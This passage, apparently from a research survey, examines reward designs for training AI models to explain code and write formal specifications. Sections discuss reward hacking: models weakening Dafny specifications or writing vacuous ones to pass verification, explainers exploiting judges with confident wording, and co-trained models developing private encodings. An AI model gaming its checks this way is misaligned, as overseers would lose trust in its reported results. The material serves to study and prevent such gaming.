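The explainer could also leave things out. For `f`, D might have four segments, A three, and B and C one each. A has more than B because it covers the cases where `k` is 0 or too large. Smith and colleagues describe the same problem with a function that returns the position of the first zero in an array, or −1 if there is none. A complete answer mentions the −1 and probably gets an extra segment for it. They suggest ignoring such segments so that students don't lose credit for being thorough. In training, a designer would have to make this exception for all kinds of edge cases, or the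 explainer would have a reason to stop mentioning them.

Other rewards may encourage paraphrase by paying for coverage. Vijayaraghavan, Mackin and colleagues (2026), in *ROSUM-MCTS*, summarise hardware designs from the bottom up. For each part of a design, a language model writes several candidate summaries, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. The reward combines fluency, a language model's judgement of correctness, and similarity to the summaries of the smaller parts inside. To compute the last of these, the system converts the summaries into numerical vectors, $E$, and compares the candidate $S$ with the average $\bar{E}$ over the smaller parts:

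$$R_{\text{content}} = \frac{\cos(E(S), \bar{E}) + 1}{2}$$

This discourages omissions, but a candidate summary that only listed what each part did would probably score well too. The method uses the reward to choose among summaries, not to train a model. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues found that a language model preferred the chosen summaries to those from a simple prompt, but they did not measure how list-like the chosen summaries were.

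### Asking for a name instead of a description

Smith, Fowler and colleagues, the group behind segment counting, also tried a much tighter length limit. In *ReDefining Code Comprehension* (2025), they asked 366 students in a final exam to give a function a better name of at most ten words. GPT-4o then wrote a function from the name, the parameters and any assumptions stated in the question, and the system tested it as before.

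Line-by-line answers almost disappeared, and nearly all the names that described the purpose precisely, such as `count_odd_nums`, passed. But some vague names also passed. One function counted the strings of a given length in a list, and GPT-4o wrote it correctly from the name `count_strings`. The name doesn't mention length, but the function took a list of strings and a whole number, and comparing the number with each string's length is one of the few sensible ways to use it.

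To make such guesses less likely to succeed, Smith and colleagues generated five functions from each name and required all five to pass. `count_strings` then failed, but `count_same_length` still passed, even though it omits what the length must match. They had set GPT-4o to give the most predictable output, so the five functions were probably very similar. More varied attempts might have exposed more guesses.

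Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they judged the names harshly, since a reader who can see the parameters may understand `count_strings`. The same applies to a code explanation next to a function's signature. But if the second model is better than a typical reader at inferring a function from its parameters, training can teach the explainer to leave out details that the model will fill in but the reader may not.

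The limit therefore replaces paraphrase with vagueness. The obvious name for `f` is `last_k_distinct`, which has the same fault as B. A student who had noticed the quirk could write `last_k_distinct_or_all_if_k_zero` within the ten-word limit, but would get no extra credit if the second model happened to use the slice `[-k:]`.

### What a successful rebuild leaves unchecked

None of these studies trained an explainer. In a close parallel, the rebuild check is applied not to programs but to *activations*, the lists of numbers that represent a language model's internal state as it processes text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to turn an activation $h$ into an English description and another to turn the description back into an activation $\hat{h}$. They used reinforcement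 learning to reward the first model for making the reconstruction error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$ small.

Some of the first model's descriptions did quote sentences from the text that the original model was processing. Another paper, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), calls such copying the usual objection to methods that describe activations in words. Copying didn't become dominant, and complete recitation was impossible because descriptions had to be under 500 tokens and the texts were longer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think copying could still become more common with enough training. A length limit shorter than the source clearly helps, but many functions are so short that it would leave no room for a useful explanation.

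The quality of the writing also fell steadily during training, since the reward didn't depend on it. In early experiments without initial training on ordinary summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. That risk is probably greater when both models learn together, as they did here, because they can develop a private encoding. A rebuild check with a fixed second model gives the explainer less opportunity to develop one.

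Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction wouldn't show that a description was a good explanation, even if it were perfectly readable. They imagine a description that lists the apologetic words on which an activation occurs, such as "sorry", and then claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The second model may need only the list of words to recover the activation. The score would then be just as high without the claim about the model's choice, and a false claim in its place might lower the score little or not at all. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result from a similar system by Slava Chalnev. Its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, which Chalnev took mostly as a sign that the reconstruction worked, not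 that the descriptions were good.

The same can happen with code. Suppose the explainer adds a sentence to D: "This gives the k most frequent elements." The sentence is false, since `f([3, 1, 3, 2], 1)` returns [2] and the most frequent element is 3. But a second model that follows D's instructions line by line will still rebuild `f`, and the explanation will pass. The check doesn't test the one sentence about purpose, which is the sentence a hurried reader is most likely to rely on.

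Šekrst and Geld's argument is philosophical, with simplified examples. They accept that changing the wording often changes the reconstruction, and a false statement of purpose could likewise lead the second model to write the wrong program. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting individual claims about the text from their descriptions. On average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were so noisy that reconstruction was only a weak test of any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

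A designer could run the same test on code explanations by deleting one sentence at a time and rebuilding the program. If the program still passed without a sentence, the check would have provided no evidence for that sentence. A verifier can also run code, which it can't do with activations, so a counterexample check would easily refute the claim about frequent elements. It couldn't refute a false claim about why someone wrote the function, such as that it lists a site's most recent visitors. Šekrst and Geld recommend presenting the part of a description that reconstruction supports separately from the rest, which would at least tell readers which sentences nobody has checked.

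### Readers who want every line

Paraphrase is sometimes acceptable. Students usually learn to trace code one step at a time before they can explain its purpose, so a beginner may need each line explained first. Smith and Zilles note that some teachers might accept correct low-level answers. For a function as short as `sum(lst)/len(lst)`, the difference between "the sum divided by the length" and "the average" may matter more in an exam than to someone reading the code.

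Line-by-line explanations can also help with debugging. B won't help someone who wants to know why `f(xs, 0)` returns the whole list, because B implies that it shouldn't. D at least points to the slice. A statement of purpose tends to describe what the programmer meant the code to do, and a bug is a difference between that and what the code does. In their work on segments, Smith and colleagues suggest showing students which line each part of their description matches so that they can find the part that is wrong, but they didn't test whether this helps.

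However, D is a poor explanation even for these readers. A beginner who doesn't understand `out[-k:]` will learn little from "returns the slice of out from −k to the end". A useful line-by-line explanation would add that a negative index counts from the end of the list, and why `k` = 0 is an exception. A rebuild check doesn't reward these additions, because a second model fluent in Python can rebuild the code without them.

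An experienced developer deciding whether to call `f` would want A, and a student trying to follow the loop would want the annotated version of D. The code and the explanation don't show which of them is asking, so a verifier would also need the reader's request to reward the right kind of explanation.

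## Rewarding an explanation for the behaviour it rules out

When `xs` is [3, 1, 3, 2] and `k` is 2, `f` never returns [3, 1]. A, B and D exclude that output, while C and E allow it. A verifier can measure how informative an explanation is by counting how many such impossible outputs it excludes. Researchers have trained models with a reward of this kind, though only to write formal specifications, where software can determine exactly what a statement excludes.

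### Rewarding proof alone

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, whose built-in verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification. In one experiment, the reward depended only on whether the program compiled with its specification added and whether the proof succeeded. More programs passed verification as training went on, but the specifications kept getting weaker. The model left out clauses that the verifier couldn't prove and wrote trivial ones that passed.

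PostcondBench tested only finished models, whereas Yan and colleagues tracked specification quality during training. Their result is therefore more direct evidence that rewarding correctness alone makes descriptions vaguer, although it still concerns formal specifications. Dafny's verifier also fails to prove some true clauses, which gave the model an extra incentive to omit difficult ones. Faulty tests would create the same incentive in a counterexample check.

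To stop the decline, Yan and colleagues added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the references, and the verifier had accepted them. The new specification has to cover every input that the reference covers, and on those inputs it has to guarantee at least as much about the output. With "ref" for the reference and "new" for the model's version, the verifier must prove

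$$\text{pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow \text{pre}_{\text{new}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (\text{post}_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow \text{post}_{\text{ref}})$$

With this reward, the decline stopped, although slightly fewer programs verified than with the simpler one. But it is all or nothing. Once a specification matches the reference, strengthening it doesn't increase the reward, so the model has little incentive to improve on a weak reference.

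### Testing specifications with impossible outputs

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, replaced the reference with tests of what a specification rules out. They prepare the tests before training begins:

1. A language model proposes inputs for the program, five by default, including boundary cases.
2. The system runs the program on each input and records the output.
3. The language model proposes three wrong outputs for each input, aimed at gaps that a weak specification might have.
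4. Another model looks for weaknesses that these tests would miss. If it finds any, the system generates more tests with those weaknesses in the prompt.

The programs are deterministic, so each input has only one possible output, and any pair with a different output is impossible. After the system removed duplicates and tests that didn't run, about 12 pairs remained for each training program.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. Suppose a weak specification requires the result for a non-empty array to be at least as large as every element. A stronger one also requires the result to be one of the elements.

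| Input | True output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The program satisfies both specifications, but the weak one rejects one in four pairs and the stronger one rejects three in four. Neither covers the empty array, so neither can reject 99 as the output for it. A model therefore can't protect its score by describing fewer inputs, because if it uses a precondition to exclude the difficult case, it also loses the credit for describing that case.

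#### The reward

During training, the model receives a program without its specification and writes eight annotated versions. Each version earns its reward in stages, and a version that fails one stage earns nothing from later ones.

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The system can extract a Dafny program from the model's answer | 0.05 |
| The program compiles | 0.15 |
| The verifier proves that the program meets the specification | 0.30 |
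| The specification rejects impossible pairs | 0.50 × share rejected |

The weak specification above would earn 0.625, and the stronger one 0.875.

Without a further rule, the specification `ensures true`, which guarantees nothing, would earn 0.50 by passing the first three stages, while an informative one that the verifier couldn't prove would earn only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give a reward of 0 to vacuous specifications, such as `ensures true` or `requires false`, a precondition that no input meets. They also give 0 to any answer that changes the program or uses `assume`, which makes the verifier accept a claim without proof.

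The rule removes only the most obvious weak specifications. Suppose a model can choose between a nearly empty specification that is certain to verify and a full one that has probability $p$ of verifying. The nearly empty one rejects no pairs and earns 0.50. The full one rejects every pair and earns 1 if it verifies and 0.20 if it doesn't, so it is the better choice when

$$0.20 + 0.80p > 0.50, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.375$$

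So even with the reward for rejection, the model does better to be vague about programs it has little chance of describing correctly.

Stages also help when every attempt fails, because partial rewards let the training algorithm distinguish between the failures. *AuXSpec* (2026) uses stages to train models to write specifications as executable postconditions, and most groups with no fully successful attempt still contributed to training. AuXSpec also counts only tests that use something the model has defined, because a test like `#guard true` passes without testing anything.

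#### Why a finer score helps

Huang and colleagues compared their reward with a Re:Form-style reward, which has the same first three stages but replaces the last with an all-or-nothing comparison against a reference. They illustrate the difference with `findItem`, which searches a list for an item with a given name and returns `found`, which is true or false. In two of its eight impossible pairs, `found` is true although nothing matches, and in the other six it is false although something matches.

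The table gives the reward for each specification if it verifies, assuming the last stage is worth 0.50 under both methods. Huang and colleagues discuss the first three specifications, and the fourth is an additional example.

| Specification | Pairs rejected | Reward with a reference | Reward in SpecRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| If `found` is true, some item matches (the reference) | 2 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
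| The reference, and if the first item matches, `found` is true | 5 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| `found` is true exactly when some item matches | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| If any item matches, `found` is true | 6 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The reference-based method gives the first three specifications the same reward, so GRPO would make no update if a group contained only these three kinds. The model trained with this method wrote the specification that rejects five pairs, while the SpecRL model wrote the one that rejects all eight.

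The fourth specification rejects three times as many pairs as the reference, but the reference-based method scores it lower because it doesn't imply what the reference states. An all-or-nothing comparison can therefore penalise an informative description for omitting something the reference happens to include.

### Results of SpecRL

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on 4,389 short programs and tested them on DafnyComp-Spec, a set of 232 longer programs averaging 227 lines. All the models had already learned some Dafny from supervised fine-tuning. The table shows completeness, the average share of impossible pairs that a single attempt rejected.

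| Model size (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | With the reference-based reward | With SpecRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16.73% | 16.96% | 18.99% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.80% | 19.51% | 22.24% |
| 3 billion | 17.14% | 17.82% | 22.69% |
| 7 billion | 18.15% | 17.58% | 24.30% |

SpecRL scored highest at every model size. On a second test set of 107 programs, the 7-billion-parameter model's completeness rose from 13.75% to 16.54% with SpecRL, compared with 14.67% with the reference-based reward.

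Some of the gain probably came from fewer basic mistakes. On DafnyComp-Spec, the share of the largest model's answers that compiled rose from 67.0% to 78.5%. If answers that didn't compile were counted as rejecting nothing, the ones that compiled rejected about 27% of pairs before training and 31% after. With the reference-based reward, 78.0% of answers compiled, but those rejected only about 23%. On that assumption, SpecRL seems to have made the specifications modestly more informative, while the reference-based reward made them less so.

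More specifications also verified, with the largest model's rate rising from about 5.4% to 10.4%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how Dafny checks programs with several parts. When one method calls another, the verifier uses only the called method's specification, not its code, so a weak specification can make the calling method impossible to prove. Informative specifications therefore helped with correctness too, but this benefit may not extend to explanations of isolated functions.

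The final scores are still low. Even the best of these models failed to reject about three quarters of the impossible pairs. GPT-5.1, a much larger general-purpose model from 2025, rejected 19.6% of them without special training, though it verified slightly more often, at 11.1%.

To find out what each part of the reward contributed, Huang and colleagues removed one stage at a time and retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

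| Reward | Completeness | Specifications that verified |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 22.24% | 4.42% |
| No reward for rejecting pairs | 19.11% | below 4.42% |
| No verification stage | 29.42% | below 1.72% |
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.80% | 1.72% |

Without the verification stage, the model's specifications rejected the most pairs but passed verification less often than before reinforcement learning. A specification can reject impossible outputs by being so strict that it also rejects the program's actual output, and one that allows no output at all would get a perfect score for completeness. A verifier that rewards an explanation for what it excludes therefore has to check that the explanation still allows the actual output.

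Completeness did not fall below its starting point when SpecRL removed the reward for rejection. This may seem to contradict Re:Form's result, but the two papers measure quality differently. SpecRL's rule against vacuous specifications also probably limited the harm from removing the reward, and the higher share of answers that compiled would have raised the average.

### The same test for explanations in prose

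Software can evaluate a Dafny postcondition on any input-output pair, but a person or a language model has to judge what a sentence rules out. The judge could receive the explanation, an input and an output, and decide whether the explanation rules out that output. The judge must not see the code, because it could then work out the true output and reject all the others regardless of the explanation.

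Four wrong outputs are enough to compare the explanations of `f`. In all of them, `xs` is [3, 1, 3, 2].

| Wrong output | Mistake that would produce it | Explanations that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 2] at k = 2 | Keeping duplicates | A, B, D |
| [3, 1] at k = 2 | Taking the first two distinct elements | A, B, D |
| [2, 1] at k = 2 | Reversing the result | A, B, D |
| [ ] at k = 0 | Treating a slice from −0 as empty | A, D |

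A and D rule out all four outputs, and B rules out three. E rules out none, and C also rules out none if "the relevant part" can mean any selection in any order. The score therefore separates A from C, which a check for errors alone can't do.

The judge must also see the true outputs, [1, 2] at `k` = 2 and [3, 1, 2] at `k` = 0, mixed in with the wrong ones. B wrongly excludes [3, 1, 2], so it fails the correctness check. If B began "For `k` of 1 or more", it would be correct and would still exclude three of the four wrong outputs. An explainer that didn't know what happened at `k` = 0 could earn partial credit by limiting its claim this way, instead of guessing or falling back on C. The next section compares ways to combine this score with the correctness score.

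Like a count of mutants, the score can't separate A from D, so discouraging paraphrase would require another measure. *AuXSpec* uses a language-model judge to classify formal specifications by how they are written. A declarative specification states the condition an answer must meet, while an enumerative one builds a list of candidates and then applies the same condition to them. A judge could sort explanations similarly, though the earlier work on counting segments suggests it would make mistakes.

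Prose explanations would also take more computation to score than formal specifications. Huang and colleagues spent about $250 generating 58,256 impossible pairs, which software then checked. Even so, scoring the answers and comparing the scores took almost half of each training step. With eight explanations and 12 pairs for each program, a judge of prose would have to make 96 decisions per program at every step, not counting true outputs. A judge that used less computation might make more mistakes. Huang and colleagues applied their reward only to Dafny, so they don't show how well it would work for prose.

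### Picking a program out from others

A verifier can test which program an explanation describes instead of which outputs it excludes. The judge receives the explanation and several programs, including the original, and the explainer earns a reward if the judge picks the original. C gives the judge little help if all the programs process lists, whereas A identifies `f` unless another program behaves the same way.

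*CoaCor* (Yao, Peddamail and Sun, 2019) was an early system that trained a model to describe code in much this way, using short SQL database queries from the programming site Stack Overflow. It first trained a search model to match questions with code. Another model then wrote a description of each query, and the search model used that description to rank the original among other queries. The reward was 1 divided by the original's rank, so first place earned 1 and third place earned one third.

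To test the descriptions, Yao and colleagues trained a new search model that saw the descriptions instead of the code. Given a person's question, it had to find the right query among 50. The table compares three ways of training the describer on two measures: the average of 1 divided by the right query's rank, and BLEU, which measures overlap with human wording.

| Training of the describer | Search score | BLEU |
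|---|---|---|
| Imitating human text | 0.424 | 10.55 |
| Reinforcement learning on BLEU | 0.381 | 12.78 |
| Reinforcement learning on search rank | 0.523 | 5.60 |

The descriptions rewarded for search rank worked almost as well for search as the code itself, which scored 0.529, but they were also the least like human text. Rewarding BLEU brought the wording closer to people's but made the descriptions less useful for finding code.

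However, the descriptions were closer to lists of search terms than to explanations. One query calculated the average time difference between two columns, grouped by a third. Its description began "average avg calculating difference day in access select distinct column value" and went on to mention months and MySQL. The query contained no days or months, and it was formatted in the style of Microsoft Access. Such terms could still raise the rank if people often used them in questions about similar code, because the reward didn't require the description to be true.

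Masud and colleagues describe a later system, QueCos, that combines search rank with BLEU, and they advise using similarity to human text only as a secondary reward for code search. A small reward for this similarity might make the writing more natural, but it wouldn't reliably remove false details.

The choice of other programs determines how much detail an explanation needs. If each fact eliminated half of the remaining candidates, six facts would be enough to identify one program among 50, because $2^6 = 64$. Among unrelated programs, "The one that removes duplicates" might be enough to identify `f`. If one candidate were a copy of `f` that returned an empty list at `k` = 0, the explanation would need to cover that case, and B would point to the wrong program. Mutants of `f` therefore make better candidates than random programs.

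Because the judge sees the code, the explainer can also describe how the code looks. "Uses a variable called `out`" may identify `f` without describing what `f` does. Renaming the variables in every candidate would remove that clue, but D would still match the original line by line.

More recently, Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, trained a model to comment on proposed code changes. They wanted to avoid comments such as "The code is unnecessarily complex and not well-written", which can be true without telling the programmer what to change. In their most successful version, a second model used the comment to revise the code, and the reward depended on how closely the result matched the developers' own revision.

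In 1,000 comparisons, OpenAI's o3-mini preferred the resulting comments 70% of the time and those from the commenting model without reinforcement learning 25% of the time. These comments recommend changes instead of explaining behaviour, and the second model could see the code, so it may sometimes have found the right change from a slight hint. The result still suggests that rewarding usefulness to another model can make comments more useful by other measures.

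### Swapping explanations between programs

Swapping is a simple way to find generic explanations. The verifier takes an explanation written for one program and checks it against others that accept the same kinds of input. If the explanation is also true of most of them, it contains little that is specific to the original program.

Here are explanations A and C and the weakened version of B from earlier, checked against `f` and three other functions, with `xs` = [3, 1, 3, 2] and every `k` from 0 to 4.

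| Explanation | `f` | `sorted(xs)[:k]` | `xs[-k:]` | `[x for x in xs if x > k]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | false | false | false |
| C | true | true | true | true |
| "Returns a list of elements of `xs` without duplicates" | true | false | false | false |

A verifier could turn this into a score by subtracting the explanation's average result on the other programs from its result on its own:

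$$\text{swap score} = s(e, x) - \text{mean}_{x' \neq x}\, s(e, x')$$

where $s(e, x)$ is 1 if explanation $e$ passes for program $x$ and 0 otherwise. A scores 1 and C scores 0. Unlike forward lift, the swap score subtracts more from generic explanations than from specific ones of the same program, so it can change which ones training favours.

The third explanation also scores 1, although it excludes none of the four wrong outputs from earlier. It distinguishes `f` from the other functions but omits which elements `f` returns and their order. Swapping is therefore better at finding explanations that would fit almost any program than at measuring how complete an explanation is. Including mutants of `f` among the other programs would reveal more of what an explanation leaves out.

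Designers can also use swaps to monitor training. They could shuffle the existing explanations among programs with matching inputs and run the verifier again. If the pass rate fell only from 95% to 90%, most of the explanations would have to be generic or the verifier too lenient. A fall to 5% would rule out both problems as the main source of the high pass rate, though it wouldn't show that the explanations covered edge cases.

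### Sources of error in rejection scores

A finite set of tests can give a vague explanation too much credit. If an explanation allowed 10% of the relevant wrong outputs and the verifier chose 12 at random, the explanation would exclude all 12 about 28% of the time. Tests can also give too little credit. The third explanation in the table above excludes none of the four outputs for `f` because none contains a duplicate. Adding [3, 3] at `k` = 2 would give the explanation credit for ruling out duplicates.

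If the tests are fixed, the explainer may also learn to cover only the cases they contain. SpecRL used the same pairs throughout training, and Huang and colleagues warn that a specification can reject all of them and still be incomplete. Drawing new inputs for each step would reduce this risk, as long as they still included edge cases.

#### Judges who guess

A judge who reads C may guess that [2, 1] is wrong because it looks less natural than [1, 2]. If the judge guessed "excluded" half the time, C would earn credit for two of the four wrong outputs on average. Mixing in true outputs helps to correct for this, if the verifier uses the difference

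$$\text{share of wrong outputs excluded} - \text{share of true outputs excluded}$$

Random guessing raises both shares equally, so C would score 0 on average. The correction doesn't work if the judge can guess which outputs are true without reading the explanation. For example, a function name like `last_k_distinct` would let the judge exclude [3, 1]. The verifier could first show the judge each pair without an explanation and drop the pairs the judge already rejects.

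The explainer might also learn to influence the judge's guesses. "Returns exactly the required elements in the correct order" rules out no particular output, but its confident wording might lead a judge to reject unusual ones. This would be harder if the judge had to identify the words that rule out an output, and allow the output if it couldn't find any.

Models that judge prose also disagree with people. Ben Sghaier and colleagues checked by hand 100 of o3-mini's choices about which comment was more useful, and agreed with 76. Deciding whether a sentence excludes an output is a different task, and newer judges may do better. But small errors matter more in training than in a one-time comparison, because the explainer can learn to produce wording that exploits them.

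#### Alterations that change nothing

Some alterations to code don't change its behaviour. For example, replacing `out.append(x)` with `out += [x]` gives a mutant of `f` that behaves identically. No correct explanation of behaviour can exclude this mutant, so an explanation shouldn't be penalised for failing to do so. Altering outputs directly avoids the problem if the program is deterministic and the new output differs from the original.

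Outputs borrowed from other programs need the same check. At `k` = 2, `sorted(xs)[:k]` returns [1, 2], which is also the correct output of `f`. Programs whose output varies between runs are more difficult. If `f` used a set and could return strings in any order, a reversed result might be valid. An explanation that correctly described the order as variable would then lose credit for failing to exclude that result, while one that wrongly described the order as fixed would gain credit. Running the program several times would catch some of these cases, but would miss any valid order that didn't appear in those runs.

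#### Incidental detail

A rejection score gives equal credit for every wrong output an explanation rules out, whether or not the error matters to a reader. Suppose a function saves an order and writes a line to a log. An explanation that reproduces the log entry's exact punctuation will rule out more altered outputs than one that says only what the function records. If most of the alterations affect the log, the explainer can score higher by describing the log's format than by explaining when an order fails to save.

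The explainer could also list example inputs with their outputs. "For [3, 1, 3, 2] and `k` = 2, returns [1, 2]" excludes all three wrong outputs for that input, but the reader learns almost nothing about other inputs. Such examples resemble the lists of trains in the experiment by Helff and colleagues. Hiding the test inputs until the explanation is complete would prevent this, but the explainer could still include irrelevant details that apply to every input, such as the log format.

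A designer could reduce the reward for trivia by choosing alterations that reflect mistakes a user might make. For `f`, whether a reader expects an empty list at `k` = 0 matters more than whether they know the function uses `append` or `+=`. These choices depend on what readers need, and a designer can't determine that by listing wrong outputs automatically.

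## Combining correctness and informativeness in one reward

A rejection score rewards an explainer for being specific, but SpecRL's ablation showed that the score must be paired with a correctness check. The designer then has to combine the two scores into one reward. The formula determines how much detail can make up for a mistake, and whether C, which contains almost no information, can score higher than B, which is wrong only about `k` = 0.

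Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A gets 1 on both. C gets 1 for correctness and 0 for informativeness. B gets 0.75 for informativeness because it excludes three of the four wrong outputs in the previous section. It gets 0.9 for correctness, assuming one test in ten uses `k` = 0.

### Four formulas

Let $c$ be correctness and $i$ informativeness. The staged reward in the last row is a simplified version of SpecRL's. It gives 0.2 for a well-formed attempt, 0.5 if the explanation passes every correctness test, and then up to 1 as informativeness rises.

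| Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, $(c+i)/2$ | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Product, $ci$ | 1 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean, $2ci/(c+i)$ | 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Staged | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A comes first under every formula. D has the same two scores, so it would tie with A. Only the staged reward puts C above B.

This difference affects training. Suppose a group contains A, C and two copies of B. Under the staged reward, the group averages 0.475, with C slightly above that and each B well below. Under the harmonic mean, the group averages 0.66, so the update favours B and strongly discourages C.

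A rule like SpecRL's, which gives empty answers 0, would put C back below B, but a nearly empty answer would still get about 0.5. The designer could reward correctness only if an explanation reaches a minimum level of informativeness, though the explainer might then produce explanations just above that minimum.

The average has a milder form of the same weakness. An explanation with scores of 0.4 and 0.5 averages 0.45, less than C, so an explainer that barely understands a program gets a higher reward by writing C. The product and the harmonic mean have the opposite fault of rewarding text that is wrong more often than right. They give that explanation 0.20 and 0.44, respectively, and give C zero.

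#### Guessing about an edge case

An explainer that doesn't know what `f` does at `k` = 0 can limit B to `k` ≥ 1, as in the previous section, and score 1 for correctness and 0.75 for informativeness. It can also guess, which produces A if the guess is right and B if it is wrong. The table shows how confident the explainer must be for guessing to have the higher expected reward.

| Formula | Reward for leaving the case out | Guessing pays above |
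|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.88 | 29% |
| Product | 0.75 | 23% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.86 | 21% |
| Staged | 0.88 | 84% |

Three of the formulas encourage the explainer to make claims that are probably false by its own estimate, because one mistake in ten tests lowers correctness by only 0.1, while a correct guess raises informativeness by 0.25. Raising correctness to a power increases the penalty for mistakes. With $c^{10} \cdot i$, B's reward falls to 0.26, and guessing raises the expected reward only when the guess is more than 66% likely to be right.

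### When a false detail costs more than a missing one

Suppose a website calls `f` to show each client the last `k` visitors, and sets `k` to 0 for clients who may see none. Those clients will see every visitor. A security reviewer who relies on B will miss this leak, but one who is given C will have to read the code. C is therefore better than B for this reader, and the staged reward ranks them correctly. The harmonic mean can't rank C above B under any weighting, because it always gives C a 0.

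However, a new team member who wants to know which of forty functions deals with duplicates can find out from B but not from C. The mistake about `k` = 0 will probably do no harm, since someone who goes on to use the function can look more closely. The average, the product and the harmonic mean all suit this reader.

People often accept some error in exchange for precision. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked participants to rank estimates of unknown quantities. In one study the quantity was the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, and the estimates included "140–150" and "50–300". Participants were told that the true number was 159, which only the wider estimate contained, but 90% still preferred the narrower one. The rankings fitted a model that adds accuracy and informativeness, which is more like averaging the two than multiplying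 them.

The narrow estimate was a near miss, however. Yaniv and Foster measure accuracy by how far the truth $t$ lies from the middle of the estimate $m$, relative to the estimate's width $g$:

$$\text{normalised error} = \frac{t - m}{g}$$

This measure gives 1.4 for the narrow estimate and −0.06 for the wide one, so it rates the wide one as much more accurate. But the two midpoints, 145 and 175, are almost equally far from 159, at distances of 14 and 16, so participants gave up little by choosing the narrow range. B's mistake is larger, because the reader expects an empty list and gets everything. The study supports tolerating small errors for the sake of detail, but it isn't evidence of how people would treat large ones.

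People also favour precision when they write estimates themselves. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) asked 43 people to answer general-knowledge questions with ranges they were 95% confident contained the right answer. Only 43% of the ranges did. To reach 95%, the typical participant would have had to make every range 17 times as wide, which would have made many of them useless. Yaniv and Foster suggest that people favour precision partly because a listener can judge at once whether an estimate is informative but discovers only later whether it was accurate.

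The same is true of code. A reader sees immediately that C is empty but learns that B is wrong only when something calls `f` with `k` = 0. Rewards based on quick preferences, whether from people or from models trained to imitate them, may therefore favor confident detail too much.

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people often gave answers they weren't confident in in order to be informative, particularly when they knew little. People could avoid this conflict between confidence and informativeness by answering "don't know" when that option was available. An explainer could avoid it the same way if it were allowed to write that the result at `k` = 0 is uncertain, as in the section on hedging.

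### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Factuality training offers a detailed test of a combined reward for prose. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer questions that call for long factual answers. An automatic checker called VeriScore splits each answer into claims and uses a language model to compare every claim with web search results. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the search results support $F$ of them, its reward is

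$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

The first term is *factual precision*, the share of claims that are true, with 1 added to the denominator so that an empty answer scores 0. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further claim worth less. Going from one true claim to two adds $0.41\lambda$, while going from 49 to 50 adds $0.02\lambda$. The third is meant to reward relevance, and its $W$ is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

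Chen and colleagues compared several settings of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred an answer over the original model's, so 50% means no change.

| Reward | Precision | True claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
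| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

#### Why precision alone didn't make answers shorter

A model rewarded only for precision can learn to write short, vague answers, for the reasons given earlier, and Chen and colleagues describe this happening in their experiments. In this comparison, however, precision rose by 24.7 points and true claims also rose, from 23.5 to 30.0. Total claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1 because unsupported claims more than halved. Supervised fine-tuning had already shortened the answers and cut true claims to 17.5 before reinforcement learning began, so reinforcement learning added detail.

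The formula helps to explain this. An answer with 30 true claims out of 40 scores $30/41 = 0.732$. Adding a claim that is certain to be true raises the score to $31/42 = 0.738$. A further claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being true exceeds the current score, so a model that still makes many mistakes gains by adding safe facts. It would gain nothing by adding them under an all-or-nothing check.

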